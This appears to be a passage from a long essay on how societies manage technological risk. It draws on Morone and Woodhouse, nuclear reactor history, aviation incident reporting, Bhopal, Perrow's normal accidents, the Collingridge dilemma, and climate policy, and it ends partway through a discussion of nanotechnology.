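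Another obstacle was the variety of American reactors. Several manufacturers had sold several generations of two different types to dozens of utilities, often with changes to suit the site. A flaw at one plant might exist at a few others of the same generation, but it was much less likely to exist in another manufacturer's reactors. Morone and Woodhouse thought the ideal might be one manufacturer selling one design to one customer, as in France, where the state utility ran nearly identical reactors.

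Standardization has a drawback that became clear much later. In late 2021 Électricité de France found cracks in the emergency cooling pipes of one reactor, and by the following spring it had shut down a dozen for inspection or repair. Because the reactors had similar designs, the company could apply what it learned at one to the others, but the others might also have the same defect.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

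On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

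The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report such incidents, but it also had the power to punish them. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the agency expected this power to discourage people from trusting a system it ran, so it asked NASA to collect the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in April 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that someone who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days. NASA then removes anything that could identify the sender and eventually destroys the original. NASA can alert people who are able to fix a problem, but it cannot order them to fix it. After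 one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month, up from about 400 at the beginning. It has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. It says the reports contributed to a 1981 rule against distracting pilots at critical stages of flight, and to the development of collision warning systems. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reporting system has prevented.

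There is better evidence that protection makes people more willing to report. In 1997 Denmark's aviation authority had to release the contents of its incident reports under a freedom of information law. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). A 2001 law made reporting compulsory, barred the authority from disclosing reports and protected people from prosecution based on them. Reports from flight crews then rose by more than 75 percent, according to ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The journalist Julian Moxon reported that air traffic controllers in the Netherlands filed half as many reports after prosecutors took three of their colleagues to court over a 1998 incident.

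The Danish law changed three things at once, so we can't tell from the increase alone whether confidentiality caused it. But reports fell sharply in both countries after people lost protection, while the duty to report stayed the same.

It is harder to tell whether more reports lead to fewer accidents. Danish officials used their reports to find that private pilots were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. They recorded 52 cases in 2003 and 9 in 2006. The decline followed a safety campaign, but pilots might also have become less diligent about reporting.

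### Fifteen thousand close calls near Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both. Helicopters were allowed to fly beneath the path of jets approaching one of the runways. A helicopter over the eastern shore of the Potomac River, at the maximum recommended altitude of 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The gap would be smaller if the helicopter flew farther west or the jet came in low.

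Many near misses were reported before the midair collision near Reagan National Airport (DCA). According to FlightGlobal, investigators found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, all recorded in a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could access. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) counts 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes between 2018 and early 2025. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. The FAA should have reviewed the routes every year but could not produce any record of having done so.

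NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) adds that the FAA did not act when local controllers raised concerns. The Washington Examiner's account of the board's findings, *NTSB*, quotes an investigator as saying that the FAA mostly examined close calls one at a time, to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and that "the pattern was missed." She also said that managers often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports made their facility look bad.

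The controllers' own alarm had a similar weakness, as researchers estimate that 81 to 87 percent of such conflict alerts are a nuisance. The alarm can be heard in 18 of the controller's transmissions from the half hour before the collision. It sounded again about 20 seconds before the aircraft collided. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could.

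The FAA removed that part of the helicopter route from its charts six weeks later. Aviation was better at getting people to report incidents than the nuclear industry had been in 1977, but the FAA, like the nuclear industry, failed at the later steps of diagnosis and correction.

### Bhopal

Shortly after midnight on December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, began escaping from a storage tank in Bhopal. Water had entered the tank and started a violent reaction. Morone and Woodhouse wrote that a poorly trained worker had let the water in while cleaning equipment. Union Carbide maintained that an employee had done it deliberately. In either case, the plant had safeguards that should have limited the damage.

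| Safeguard | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| Cooling unit on the tank | Off, apparently to save money |
| Limit on how full the tank could be | 75 percent full, against a recommended 50 |
| Pressure gauges | Ignored, because they often malfunctioned |
| Spare tank | Already full |
| Equipment for burning off gas | Out of service, and suitable only for small leaks |
| Water spray | Pumps too weak to reach the gas |
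| Buses for evacuating neighbors | Left in the parking lot when workers fled |

A supervisor who heard about the leak waited about an hour, until after a tea break, before acting. Several layers of protection looked independent in the plans, but poor management and cost cutting had weakened most of them together, much as one flood disabled the generators at Fukushima.

There were warnings before the Bhopal disaster too. A leak killed a worker at the plant in 1981, and in 1982 a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, began predicting a disaster. In September 1984 company inspectors warned that a runaway reaction could occur in tanks of methyl isocyanate, the chemical later released at Bhopal, at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The company did not pass the warning on to Bhopal.

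Morone and Woodhouse drew a broader lesson about hazards left out of the system entirely. American experts had spent years debating small improvements to reactors, while foreign plants owned by American chemical companies received little attention. The United States had also made no special provision for hazardous waste before the 1970s. A reporting system cannot correct such oversights, because it collects reports only from the industries and countries that take part. Somebody has to compare whole classes of risk to find those that no one is monitoring.

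Chemical companies around the world reviewed their safety procedures after Bhopal. Even so, a leak at the Institute plant in 1985 revealed serious failures in its management and equipment. In 1986 Congress required companies to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they kept.

### Accidents that nobody can design out

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better learning could make every technology safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of work on Three Mile Island, he classified technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to another, with little time or slack to stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. A reactor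 is both complex and tightly coupled, so small failures will sometimes combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Adding safeguards may not help, because each one also adds parts that can fail or mislead. In 1966 a metal plate installed as an extra safety measure came loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocking the coolant and causing some of the fuel to melt. The indicator light at Three Mile Island was another safeguard that made an accident worse.

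Perrow also thought these systems make contradictory demands on the people who run them. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot to work things out themselves. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict recombinant DNA research, and keep improving aviation and chemical plants.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that seemed to escape this contradiction, which they called high-reliability organizations. On aircraft carriers, officers gave the orders in quiet periods, but during busy flight operations authority shifted to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck could stop a landing. The crews also rewarded candor. When a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported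 losing a tool on the flight deck, officers diverted the aircraft overhead to bases on land until someone found it. The next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

This research is good evidence that people can combine central control with local judgment, but the researchers had chosen organizations with excellent records. Carrier crews also practice landings constantly and see the results at once, whereas reactor operators cannot practice on real meltdowns.

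Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the official record suggested, some of them caused by safeguards. In 1968 a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, in Greenland. It had been assigned to monitor a missile-warning radar there, so that commanders could tell an attack from a communications failure. If it had hit the radar, the crash might have looked like an attack. Sagan judged that the evidence favored Perrow's theory, although the United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

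Perrow's theory fits other cases poorly. It offers no way to measure complexity or coupling, so people can easily decide after an accident that the system was highly complex and tightly coupled. Perrow placed recombinant DNA research close to nuclear power in complexity and coupling, yet thousands of laboratories did this research without a demonstrated hazard. He later accepted that Bhopal had not been a normal accident, because ordinary neglect was enough to explain it.

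Andrew Hopkins went further in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), arguing that poor management explained even Perrow's main example. The Davis-Besse record supports Hopkins. Before the accident, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had described the operators' likely mistake and told the people who could have corrected the instructions, so the warning was clear even without hindsight.

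Perrow's argument is stronger as a reason not to rely on learning alone. People missed warnings before both Three Mile Island and Bhopal. The Three Mile Island accident did little harm to the public largely because the reactor had a containment building, which worked even though nobody had acted on the Davis-Besse reports.

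## Keeping a technology small and slow enough to correct

An accident report helps only if it is still practical to change whatever caused the accident. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought that it often isn't. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow."

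*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of lead in gasoline. Today the harms are obvious, but cars are difficult to change because so many other things depend on them, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

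Slow feedback lets harm build up unnoticed, as with a chemical whose use doubles every five years. Entrenchment is a different problem, since it makes a technology hard to change even after the harm is known. The 1974 warning about CFCs applied to every use at once, but companies replaced them in most spray cans long before they had a substitute for refrigerators. An earlier warning would have helped in both cases, but it would not have made CFCs any easier to replace in refrigerators.

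*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that Collingridge himself criticized the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. The main one was to favor decisions that are easy to correct. A mistake in such a decision is quick to discover, does little damage in the meantime, and is cheap to fix.

### What makes a technology inflexible

Genus and Stirling list four signs of inflexibility drawn from Collingridge's work, including *The Management of Scale* (1992). Collingridge applied them to nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise buildings, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

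| Mark | How it raises the cost of an error |
|---|---|
| Large units | One mistake affects a lot of output, and there are few units to compare |
| Long lead times | Builders commit to later units before the first one has run |
| High capital cost | Owners have spent most of the money before they learn anything |
| Dependence on special infrastructure | Abandoning the technology also wastes the facilities built to serve it |

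Suppose an industry orders ten plants a year, each plant takes six years to build, and a design fault appears after two years of operation. The industry will have ordered 80 plants by the time anyone sees the fault. If each plant took one year to build, it would have ordered 30.

Planners can also entrench a technology by trying to be careful. Collingridge called one version of this the "hedging circle." If electricity planners fear a shortage, they forecast high demand and build large plants to meet it. Customers then get used to the plentiful supply and use more, which seems to confirm the forecast. The planners never find out whether a smaller program would have been enough.

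Inflexibility also depends on how people organize a project. In *Can Government Information-Systems Be Inflexible Technology*, Collingridge and Margetts (1994) examined the computerization of Britain's social security system. They argued that large government computing projects can be inflexible, even though information technology doesn't have to be and more flexible alternatives are always available.

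### How reactors outran experience

In *The demise of nuclear energy*, Morone and Woodhouse similarly argued that American nuclear power could have taken many technical and organizational forms, and that political and economic choices in the 1950s and 1960s determined which one it took. They most wanted to revisit the choices about how fast the industry enlarged its reactors and how widely it deployed them.

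The New Atlantis describes how the options narrowed. The AEC at first studied several types of reactor, but the Navy wanted one for submarines as soon as possible. Captain Hyman Rickover ran both the Navy's reactor program and the AEC's reactor development division. Westinghouse built a light-water reactor, cooled by ordinary water, for the submarine *Nautilus*, and General Electric built one cooled by liquid sodium for the *Seawolf*. After the sodium leaked during tests, Rickover chose the water-cooled design for the fleet.

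By then, budget cuts early in Eisenhower's presidency had ended work on an alternative for civilian use. *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development* (Allen, 1976) reports that the government chose the pressurized-water reactor in 1953 because it promised reliable power soon, although other designs might have produced cheaper power in the long run. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* reports that the first plant of this kind, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, used a modified naval reactor. It began operating in 1957 and produced 60 megawatts.

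In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse offered to build complete nuclear plants at a fixed price. They expected to lose money on the early ones and recover it later as experience reduced their costs. Larger plants cost less per unit of output, so utilities ordered large ones. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority ordered reactors of about 1,100 megawatts for Browns Ferry, in Alabama. The first began commercial operation in 1974. By then American utilities had ordered more than 200 reactors, including every one they completed in the twentieth century. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry led analysts to study fire in detail, but it came too late to influence any of those orders.

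Morone and Woodhouse thought reactor developers could have taken a slower path. The New Atlantis, drawing on their argument, suggests that developers could have looked for a safer kind of reactor and then worked on making it cheaper. Instead, they chose an economical design and tried to make it safe as they went along, even after reactors had grown so large that containment was no longer guaranteed to hold.

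Lead times and costs then rose together. In the late 1970s the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that planning, licensing and building a reactor took 10 to 11 years, up from 6 to 7 a decade earlier. Delay alone makes a plant more expensive, because the owner pays interest before the plant earns anything. If the owner spends evenly over the project and borrows at 10 percent a year, interest adds about 37 percent to the cost of a six-year project and 72 percent to that of a ten-year one.

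The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) reports that the cost of the most expensive American plant rose by 30 percent, adjusted for inflation, between 1971 and 1980. The most expensive plant to open between 1981 and 1984 cost twice as much as the most expensive one from 1977 to 1980. These figures are a poor guide to the cost of a typical plant. The council attributed part of the increase to redesigning and refitting plants to meet new regulations. The industry could still correct its errors, but only by changing plants it had already designed or built.

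Comanche Peak, in Texas, was an extreme case. A citizens' group led by Juanita Ellis, a church secretary, pressed a former engineer's complaint, and inspectors then found more than five thousand defective pipe supports. The plant opened in 1990 at a cost of $11 billion, compared with an original estimate of $780 million, though some of the difference was inflation.

### Was a slower path really open?

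Manufacturers had a good reason to build larger reactors. What Is Nuclear's *Economics of nuclear power* recounts that engineers had spent about twenty years trying dozens of coolants, fuels and layouts. By the late 1950s, medium-sized light-water reactors were fairly reliable, and enlarging them looked like the way to make their power cheap. Engineers often estimate that a plant's cost is proportional to its size raised to the power of 0.6. On that assumption, a reactor six times as powerful costs about 2.9 times as much (6^0.6), which roughly halves the cost per kilowatt.

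That is a strong argument against staying at 200 megawatts forever, but a weaker one against taking intermediate steps. The estimate holds only if the larger plant is otherwise the same. If extra safety equipment and longer construction double the cost per kilowatt, the saving disappears. People could learn how much extra equipment large reactors would need only by building and running them.

Even in hindsight, nobody can prove that another type of reactor would have done better. The alternatives had problems too, as the sodium leak on the *Seawolf* and the partial meltdown of the sodium-cooled Fermi reactor showed. But the case for going more slowly does not depend on knowing which design was best, because it was already clear in 1966 that the reactors on order were several times larger than any commercial reactor then running. The AEC had also developed many types of reactor by then, so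 the main loss of variety came when utilities placed their orders. The AEC later narrowed its research too. Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, describes how its head of reactor development, Milton Shaw, concentrated the civilian program on a single type, the sodium-cooled breeder.

Nuclear power might have run into trouble even if it had grown more slowly. GAO, the congressional audit agency, reported that most of the earlier plants were finished on time and at reasonable cost. It attributed the cancellation of more than 100 plants to a series of events that began with the recession of 1973 and 1974 and culminated in the accident at Three Mile Island. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* blames the decline more on poor economics and regulation than on public fear. A slower program would have faced the same recession but would probably have lost less,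 because utilities with shorter lead times would not have had to order plants to meet demand they expected a decade later.

Morone and Woodhouse's claim that different safety decisions would have preserved public confidence is harder to support, because nobody can rerun the history. France's experience also weakens the case against building quickly. France standardized on light-water reactors in the 1970s and eventually got most of its electricity from them, although the cracks discovered in 2021 put a dozen out of service at about the same time.

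### Small units and fast learning

Danish wind power developed much as Morone and Woodhouse wanted reactors to. In the 1970s the governments of Denmark, Germany and the United States tried to scale up wind turbines as fast as possible, and none of their programs produced a reliable machine. Meanwhile a Danish carpenter, Christian Riisager, was building turbines from off-the-shelf parts. By 1980 he had sold more than fifty, each producing 22 kilowatts. Other small firms followed. Buyers could claim a government credit only for licensed models, so manufacturers had to submit their turbines for testing at a public research station, which also gave them engineering advice. Owners and manufacturers shared what they learned in a monthly journal. By 1989 Danish companies were making reliable 500-kilowatt turbines, and by the early 2000s they had 45 percent of the world market.

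The turbines grew about 23-fold in nine years. Reactors grew no faster, about 18-fold in the nine years between the opening of Shippingport and the Browns Ferry order. But unlike reactor makers, turbine makers could build and run one size before they settled on the next. They could also tolerate more mistakes, since a broken turbine endangers few people.

Matching the capacity of one 1,000-megawatt reactor takes 2.5 million 400-watt solar panels. A panel manufacturer can change the design between batches, while the reactor gives its builders one chance to learn. For decades the price of solar modules has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time total production doubled, whereas American and French reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them. In a 2020 paper in *Science*, Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared many energy technologies and found that those with smaller units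 tended to improve and spread faster.

Size is probably only one of the reasons. Solar panels are also simpler than reactors, are made in factories and need no protection against a meltdown. South Korea reported that costs fell as it built a series of large reactors of similar design, so repetition may matter as much as size.

### Four rules and what they cost

These cases suggest four rules for developing a technology that could cause great harm:

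1. Increase the scale in small steps, and run each size long enough for its main faults to appear before ordering the next.
2. Keep several designs in development until at least some have a record of ordinary use.
3. Avoid depending on the technology until it has such a record, and keep an older way of meeting the same need available.
4. Decide in advance what evidence would justify withdrawing the technology, what would replace it and who would pay.

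The United States only partly followed the last rule with reactors. Owners must set aside money to dismantle their plants, but regulators licensed the plants before the country had a permanent place for the waste, and it still had none half a century later.

Trying a variety of designs costs money, and scaling up in small steps takes time. In the 1950s the AEC budgeted $200 million, or about $2 billion in today's money, to develop five experimental reactors over five years. If regulators had let each new reactor be twice as large as the last, but only after the last had run for two years, going from 60 megawatts to 960 would have taken four steps. If each reactor took six years to build, the process would have lasted 32 years, until 1989.

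People would have kept burning coal while reactors were delayed. By one estimate, pollution from American coal plants killed 23,600 people in 2004. If reactors could have replaced a tenth of those plants, each year of delay at that rate would have led to more than 2,000 deaths. The same difficulty arises with climate change, and Genus and Stirling accept that the need for rapid, large-scale change raises serious questions about Collingridge's incremental approach.

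Developers can avoid much of this delay by choosing designs that are quick to build. If each reactor had taken one year to build instead of six, the same four steps would have taken 12 years, with just as much operating experience at each size.

Croy's more basic objection was that flexibility is expensive, and people who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Croy recommended keeping some easily corrected designs in development, without requiring every design to be easy to correct.

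This is a good reason not to apply the four rules to every new product. It is less persuasive for reactors, because the AEC had known since the Brookhaven study of 1957, nine years before the Browns Ferry order, that a severe accident might kill thousands of people. That was enough to justify paying for smaller steps, even though the AEC did not know how such an accident would begin.

### Where the dilemma is weaker

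Edward Parson, a legal scholar who studied the ozone treaty, thinks the dilemma is real but applies much more to some risks than to others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) identifies three situations in which governments have usually coped well.

| Situation | Example | What makes control easier |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology does harm in a familiar way | Air pollutants from combustion | Regulators already understand the harm |
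| Operators can build precaution into equipment and routines | Reactors and airliners | Competent organizations run the systems, and almost everyone accepts strict controls |
| The danger comes from scientific research | Recombinant DNA | Funders can restrict or pause the work |

Technologies have been harder to control when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, as with CFCs. They have also been harder to control when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, as with drivers using smartphones, or when one name covers many different techniques, as with synthetic biology and artificial intelligence.

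Parson is right that the dilemma is not universal, but reactors are a poor counterexample. Parson judged them mainly by how many people they had killed, and by that measure they have done well, whereas Collingridge asked how easily people could change them. Utilities kept reactors safe largely by adding equipment to a design they could no longer afford to replace. Parson also acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to show that rare accidents are under control.

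Limiting a technology's scale reduces the damage whatever its cause, so the four rules matter more when nobody has identified the harm yet than in Parson's easier cases, where regulators already have the knowledge or the power they need. For the harder cases, Parson proposes imposing broader controls earlier and making them easy to tighten or loosen, but concedes that this would shift some power from elected bodies to technical experts.

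Small units can also make a technology harder to control. Parson describes gene-editing kits that sell for about $200 and might let thousands of hobbyists design microbes at home. By Collingridge's four marks, such a kit is extremely flexible, because it is small and cheap and needs little special infrastructure. But no regulator could find and recall every kit, let alone every microbe made with one. Governments could control CFCs more easily because a few large companies made most of them. When anyone can buy or copy a technology, regulators have to act before it goes on sale to limit how many people get it.

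## How much the historical record proves

Morone and Woodhouse gave regulators' strategies part of the credit for the absence of a catastrophe in the United States. This conclusion is open to doubt even if the record was clean and the strategies were sensible, because a badly run country can also go decades without a disaster.

Whether the record was free of catastrophe depends on what counts as one. Morone and Woodhouse reported that chemicals in workplaces and consumer products, together with air and water pollution, caused 4 to 10 percent of American cancer deaths. About 460,000 Americans died of cancer in 1985, so that is 18,000 to 46,000 deaths a year. This is more than the thousands of deaths a year they had in mind as a catastrophe, but they did not call it one, partly because much of the harm came from older workplace hazards such as asbestos, mining and welding. They also found no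 general cancer epidemic, which was a fair answer to people who had predicted one. But by their own estimate, the country had still suffered large losses of life, even though it had avoided sudden disasters on that scale.

### Luck, delay and one-off reactions

The three rival explanations for the record are luck, harm still to come, and one-off reactions. Morone and Woodhouse did not try to estimate how much of the record each one accounts for.

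Delayed harm looks more important now than it did in 1986. By then, the ozone hole was already opening, PFAS were spreading through water supplies, and the planet was warming.

Morone and Woodhouse argued that the safety measures were not one-off reactions, pointing out that the NIH's strategy for recombinant DNA was identical to the one reactor regulators had started with. But people who face similar problems can reach similar solutions without learning from each other. Morone and Woodhouse themselves wrote that society had been using these measures without clearly perceiving that a repertoire was evolving. The record is therefore better evidence that many officials acted sensibly than that the country had a system.

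Luck is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out when a system has had no catastrophes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-run system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and a badly run one has a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of getting through 30 years without a catastrophe is 0.999^30, or 97 percent, for the well-run system and 0.99^30, or 74 percent, for the badly run one. The clean record is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under good management. Someone who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the system was well run should raise that to 57 percent.

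The result depends on how bad the alternative is.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe if badly run | Chance of 30 clean years if badly run | Chance that the system is well run, given 30 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 74% | 57% |
| 1 in 20 | 21% | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 4% | 96% |

Thirty years without a catastrophe are good evidence against terrible management, but hardly help us tell good management from mediocre management with some luck. In the first row, it would take about 330 such years for the evidence to favor good management by 20 to 1.

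Counting five technologies instead of one strengthens the evidence a little. If each had run for 30 years and their risks were independent, the record would be about 3.9 times as likely under good management, which would raise the 57 percent to 80 percent. But two of the five cases provided little evidence by 1986, because recombinant DNA research was little more than a decade old and Morone and Woodhouse did not expect the greenhouse effect to do actual harm for at least half a century.

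### Which cases get into the record

The five cases were also far from a random sample. All were well-known controversies in which scientists or campaigners had already raised the alarm, so the sample excluded any hazard that nobody had noticed. Restricting the study to one country also excluded relevant cases, since a worldwide study of pesticide plants would have included Bhopal.

To show that the strategies prevented disasters, a researcher would need to compare technologies managed this way with equally dangerous ones that were not. Morone and Woodhouse came closest to this when they compared Bhopal with Three Mile Island. People made many errors at both, but the reactor had working protection against the worst outcome and the chemical plant did not. The comparison is suggestive, but a reactor in Pennsylvania and a pesticide plant in India differed in many other ways.

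Catastrophes large enough to kill the people who would study them pose a further problem. Morone and Woodhouse would have survived most of the disasters they had in mind, and would probably have written a different book afterward. A disaster that ended civilization would leave no historians. Every historian will therefore find that no such disaster has happened, whether people managed the danger well or were lucky. If historians can make the comparison only in worlds that survived, the ratio of 1.3 falls to exactly 1, and the clean record does not favor either explanation.

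Some philosophers reject that last step. They argue that observers are more likely to exist in a well-run world, so their survival is some evidence that they live in one. Even on this view, the evidence would be no stronger than the weak evidence in the original calculation.

Smaller accidents and deliberate tests largely avoid these problems, because people survive them and can see which safeguard worked. The containment building at Three Mile Island and the volunteers who swallowed K-12 both provided such evidence. It supports particular precautions, even if the absence of catastrophe proves little.

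### Climate change, where protection never began

One of the five histories, that of climate change, is a counterexample to the main inference. By 1986 climate change had also caused no catastrophe, but this was because the harm was slow to arrive. No government had done anything about it beyond paying for research.

The basic science of global warming was old. The British scientist John Tyndall described in 1863 how water vapor lets sunlight in but traps heat on its way out. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the air's carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the same way, would warm the earth by about 6°C. By the early 1980s, credible estimates for a doubling ranged from 1.5 to 4.5°C.

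Two American reports gave opposite advice in late 1983. The National Research Council put the chance of a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide at 27 percent by 2050 and 50 percent by 2065. It considered the possible disruption serious, but thought the evidence justified "primarily increased monitoring and vigilance and not immediate action." The EPA's report argued for acting soon despite the uncertainty, and the Reagan administration quickly disavowed it.

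The EPA's calculations also showed that acting would be hard. A worldwide tax that raised the price of coal by about half, and of other fossil fuels according to their carbon content, would reduce carbon dioxide emissions by only 18 percent by 2050. The same tax imposed by the United States alone would have about a third of that effect. Enough sycamores to absorb fifty years of emissions would cover an area roughly the size of Europe.

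The council's long list of research topics set no priorities. Scientists had probably tripled the total research on the problem between 1979 and 1985 but had barely narrowed the range of expected warming. A 1985 study suggested that most of the warming from some gases already in the air had not yet appeared, so governments that waited for clear evidence might act too late to prevent much of it. Morone and Woodhouse wanted analysts to look for affordable combinations of measures, such as some reforestation, limits on the highest-carbon fuels and crops suited to drier weather. But they suspected that fundamental obstacles would prevent effective action for the foreseeable future.

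They were partly right. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, agreed to binding limits for industrialized countries in 1997, and let each country set its own target in the 2015 Paris Agreement. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still rose from about 20 billion tonnes a year in the mid-1980s to more than 37 billion in 2024. The World Meteorological Organization reported that carbon dioxide in the air averaged 423.9 parts per million that year, about 50 percent more than before industrialization, and that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time.

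Climate agreements and cheaper clean energy have probably reduced expected warming somewhat. In 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, compared with 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

The ozone treaty succeeded under conditions that were mostly missing here:

- **Cheap first steps.** Companies could easily replace the propellant in spray cans, but fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. This has changed a great deal. The cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023.
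- **A clear signal.** Climate scientists had nothing like the ozone hole to point to. The world warmed by about 0.6°C between 1880 and 1940, cooled by about 0.3°C over the next thirty years, and then began to warm again.
- **A party able to act.** Most CFCs came from a few companies, whereas almost everyone burns fossil fuels. Even China, now the largest emitter, produces only about a third of the carbon dioxide from them.

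The lack of a clear warming signal probably mattered least in the long run. In 1995 the United Nations' climate panel concluded that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate, and emissions kept rising for decades afterward. Better evidence could not make fossil fuels easy to replace or give any one government control over them. Research into substitutes could have started before the signal appeared. A cheap substitute also reduces the need for worldwide agreement, because countries have their own reasons to adopt it.

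Morone and Woodhouse's most successful proposal was to focus more on greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which they said got almost all the attention even though other gases might be easier to control. The Montreal Protocol proved them right by eliminating CFCs, which are also powerful greenhouse gases.

They also thought scientists should study whether sulfur dioxide or dust in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but warned that this might be more dangerous than the warming itself. The idea, now called solar geoengineering, is poorly suited to trial and error. Scientists could learn how the particles behave from a small release, but to learn how rainfall around the world would respond, they would need a large release lasting years, which would already be affecting billions of people by the time the results were known.

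### What reviewers and scholars made of it

Lowrance wrote in *And Grappling With Its Risks* that when the book appeared, after Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, people could hardly have been more sensitive to its central question. The Christian Science Monitor found helpful insights in the book but considered it "mostly a handbook," fairly limited in scope and depth.

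The September 1986 Los Angeles Times review *Warding Off Technological Calamities* praised the case studies and recommendations but objected strongly that Morone and Woodhouse had chosen to leave out the politics of each controversy. They had done so even though they kept returning to the question of how safe is safe enough, which science cannot answer. The reviewer observed that people often reach their conclusions first and then decide which uncertainties matter. President Reagan thought the uncertainties about nuclear power were insignificant but for years treated those about acid rain as a reason to wait, while his opponents took the opposite position on both.

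Morone and Woodhouse explained that they left out lobbying, lawsuits and shifts in public opinion because they regarded these as short-lived and wanted to find strategies that would last. That reasoning works reasonably well for recombinant DNA, where the political fight faded within a few years, but badly for climate change, where political opposition has lasted for decades and is a large part of why protection never began.

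Political scientists had broader doubts about incrementalism, the theory behind the book. Critics commonly said that it lacked goals, favored the status quo, suited only a limited range of problems and was hostile to analysis. In 1992 Woodhouse and a colleague disputed all four criticisms but conceded that the idea had produced little cumulative research. In particular, scholars had never made a sustained effort to explain how officials could get better at it.

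More than twenty years later, Bendor's *Incrementalism* was harsher. Lindblom's original article had more than 8,400 citations by 2014, but Bendor called it "a spent intellectual force" in the study of public administration. Its rules of thumb are still used, especially in computer science and operations research, where researchers search near an existing solution, adjust it repeatedly and combine the work of many people. They often also calculate the best available option, a step Lindblom distrusted. These successes show that the rules are useful, but they are weak evidence about technologies whose failures could kill thousands of people, because a programmer can usually run a failed search again.

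### Nanotechnology, driverless cars and the pace of change

Later writers applied related ideas to new technologies and paid more attention to who makes the decisions. In *Small Is Powerful*, Sarewitz and Woodhouse examined nanotechnology, the design of materials and devices at the molecular scale. They complained that a small group of technical experts, mostly affluent men in North America, was deciding to remake the world without enough time for public debate. Some of the predicted harms were ordinary. For example, tiny sensors might detect diseases so early that doctors would treat many people who would never have become ill.

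Other fears about nanotechnology were extreme. The engineer Eric Drexler had warned in 1986 that machines able to copy themselves might spread and destroy the living world, and the computer scientist Bill Joy revived the fear in 2000. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied that such machines would never exist. Sarewitz and Woodhouse did not claim to know who was right. They thought Joy's extrapolations were at least as reasonable as those of the technology's promoters, and that his warning deserved special consideration because the possible loss was so large. Their view is close to the 1986 rule of preparing for the worst credible case, but they emphasized bringing people with different interests into the decision more. Guston and Sarewitz (2002) also used nanotechnology as their example when they proposed "real-time" technology assessment.

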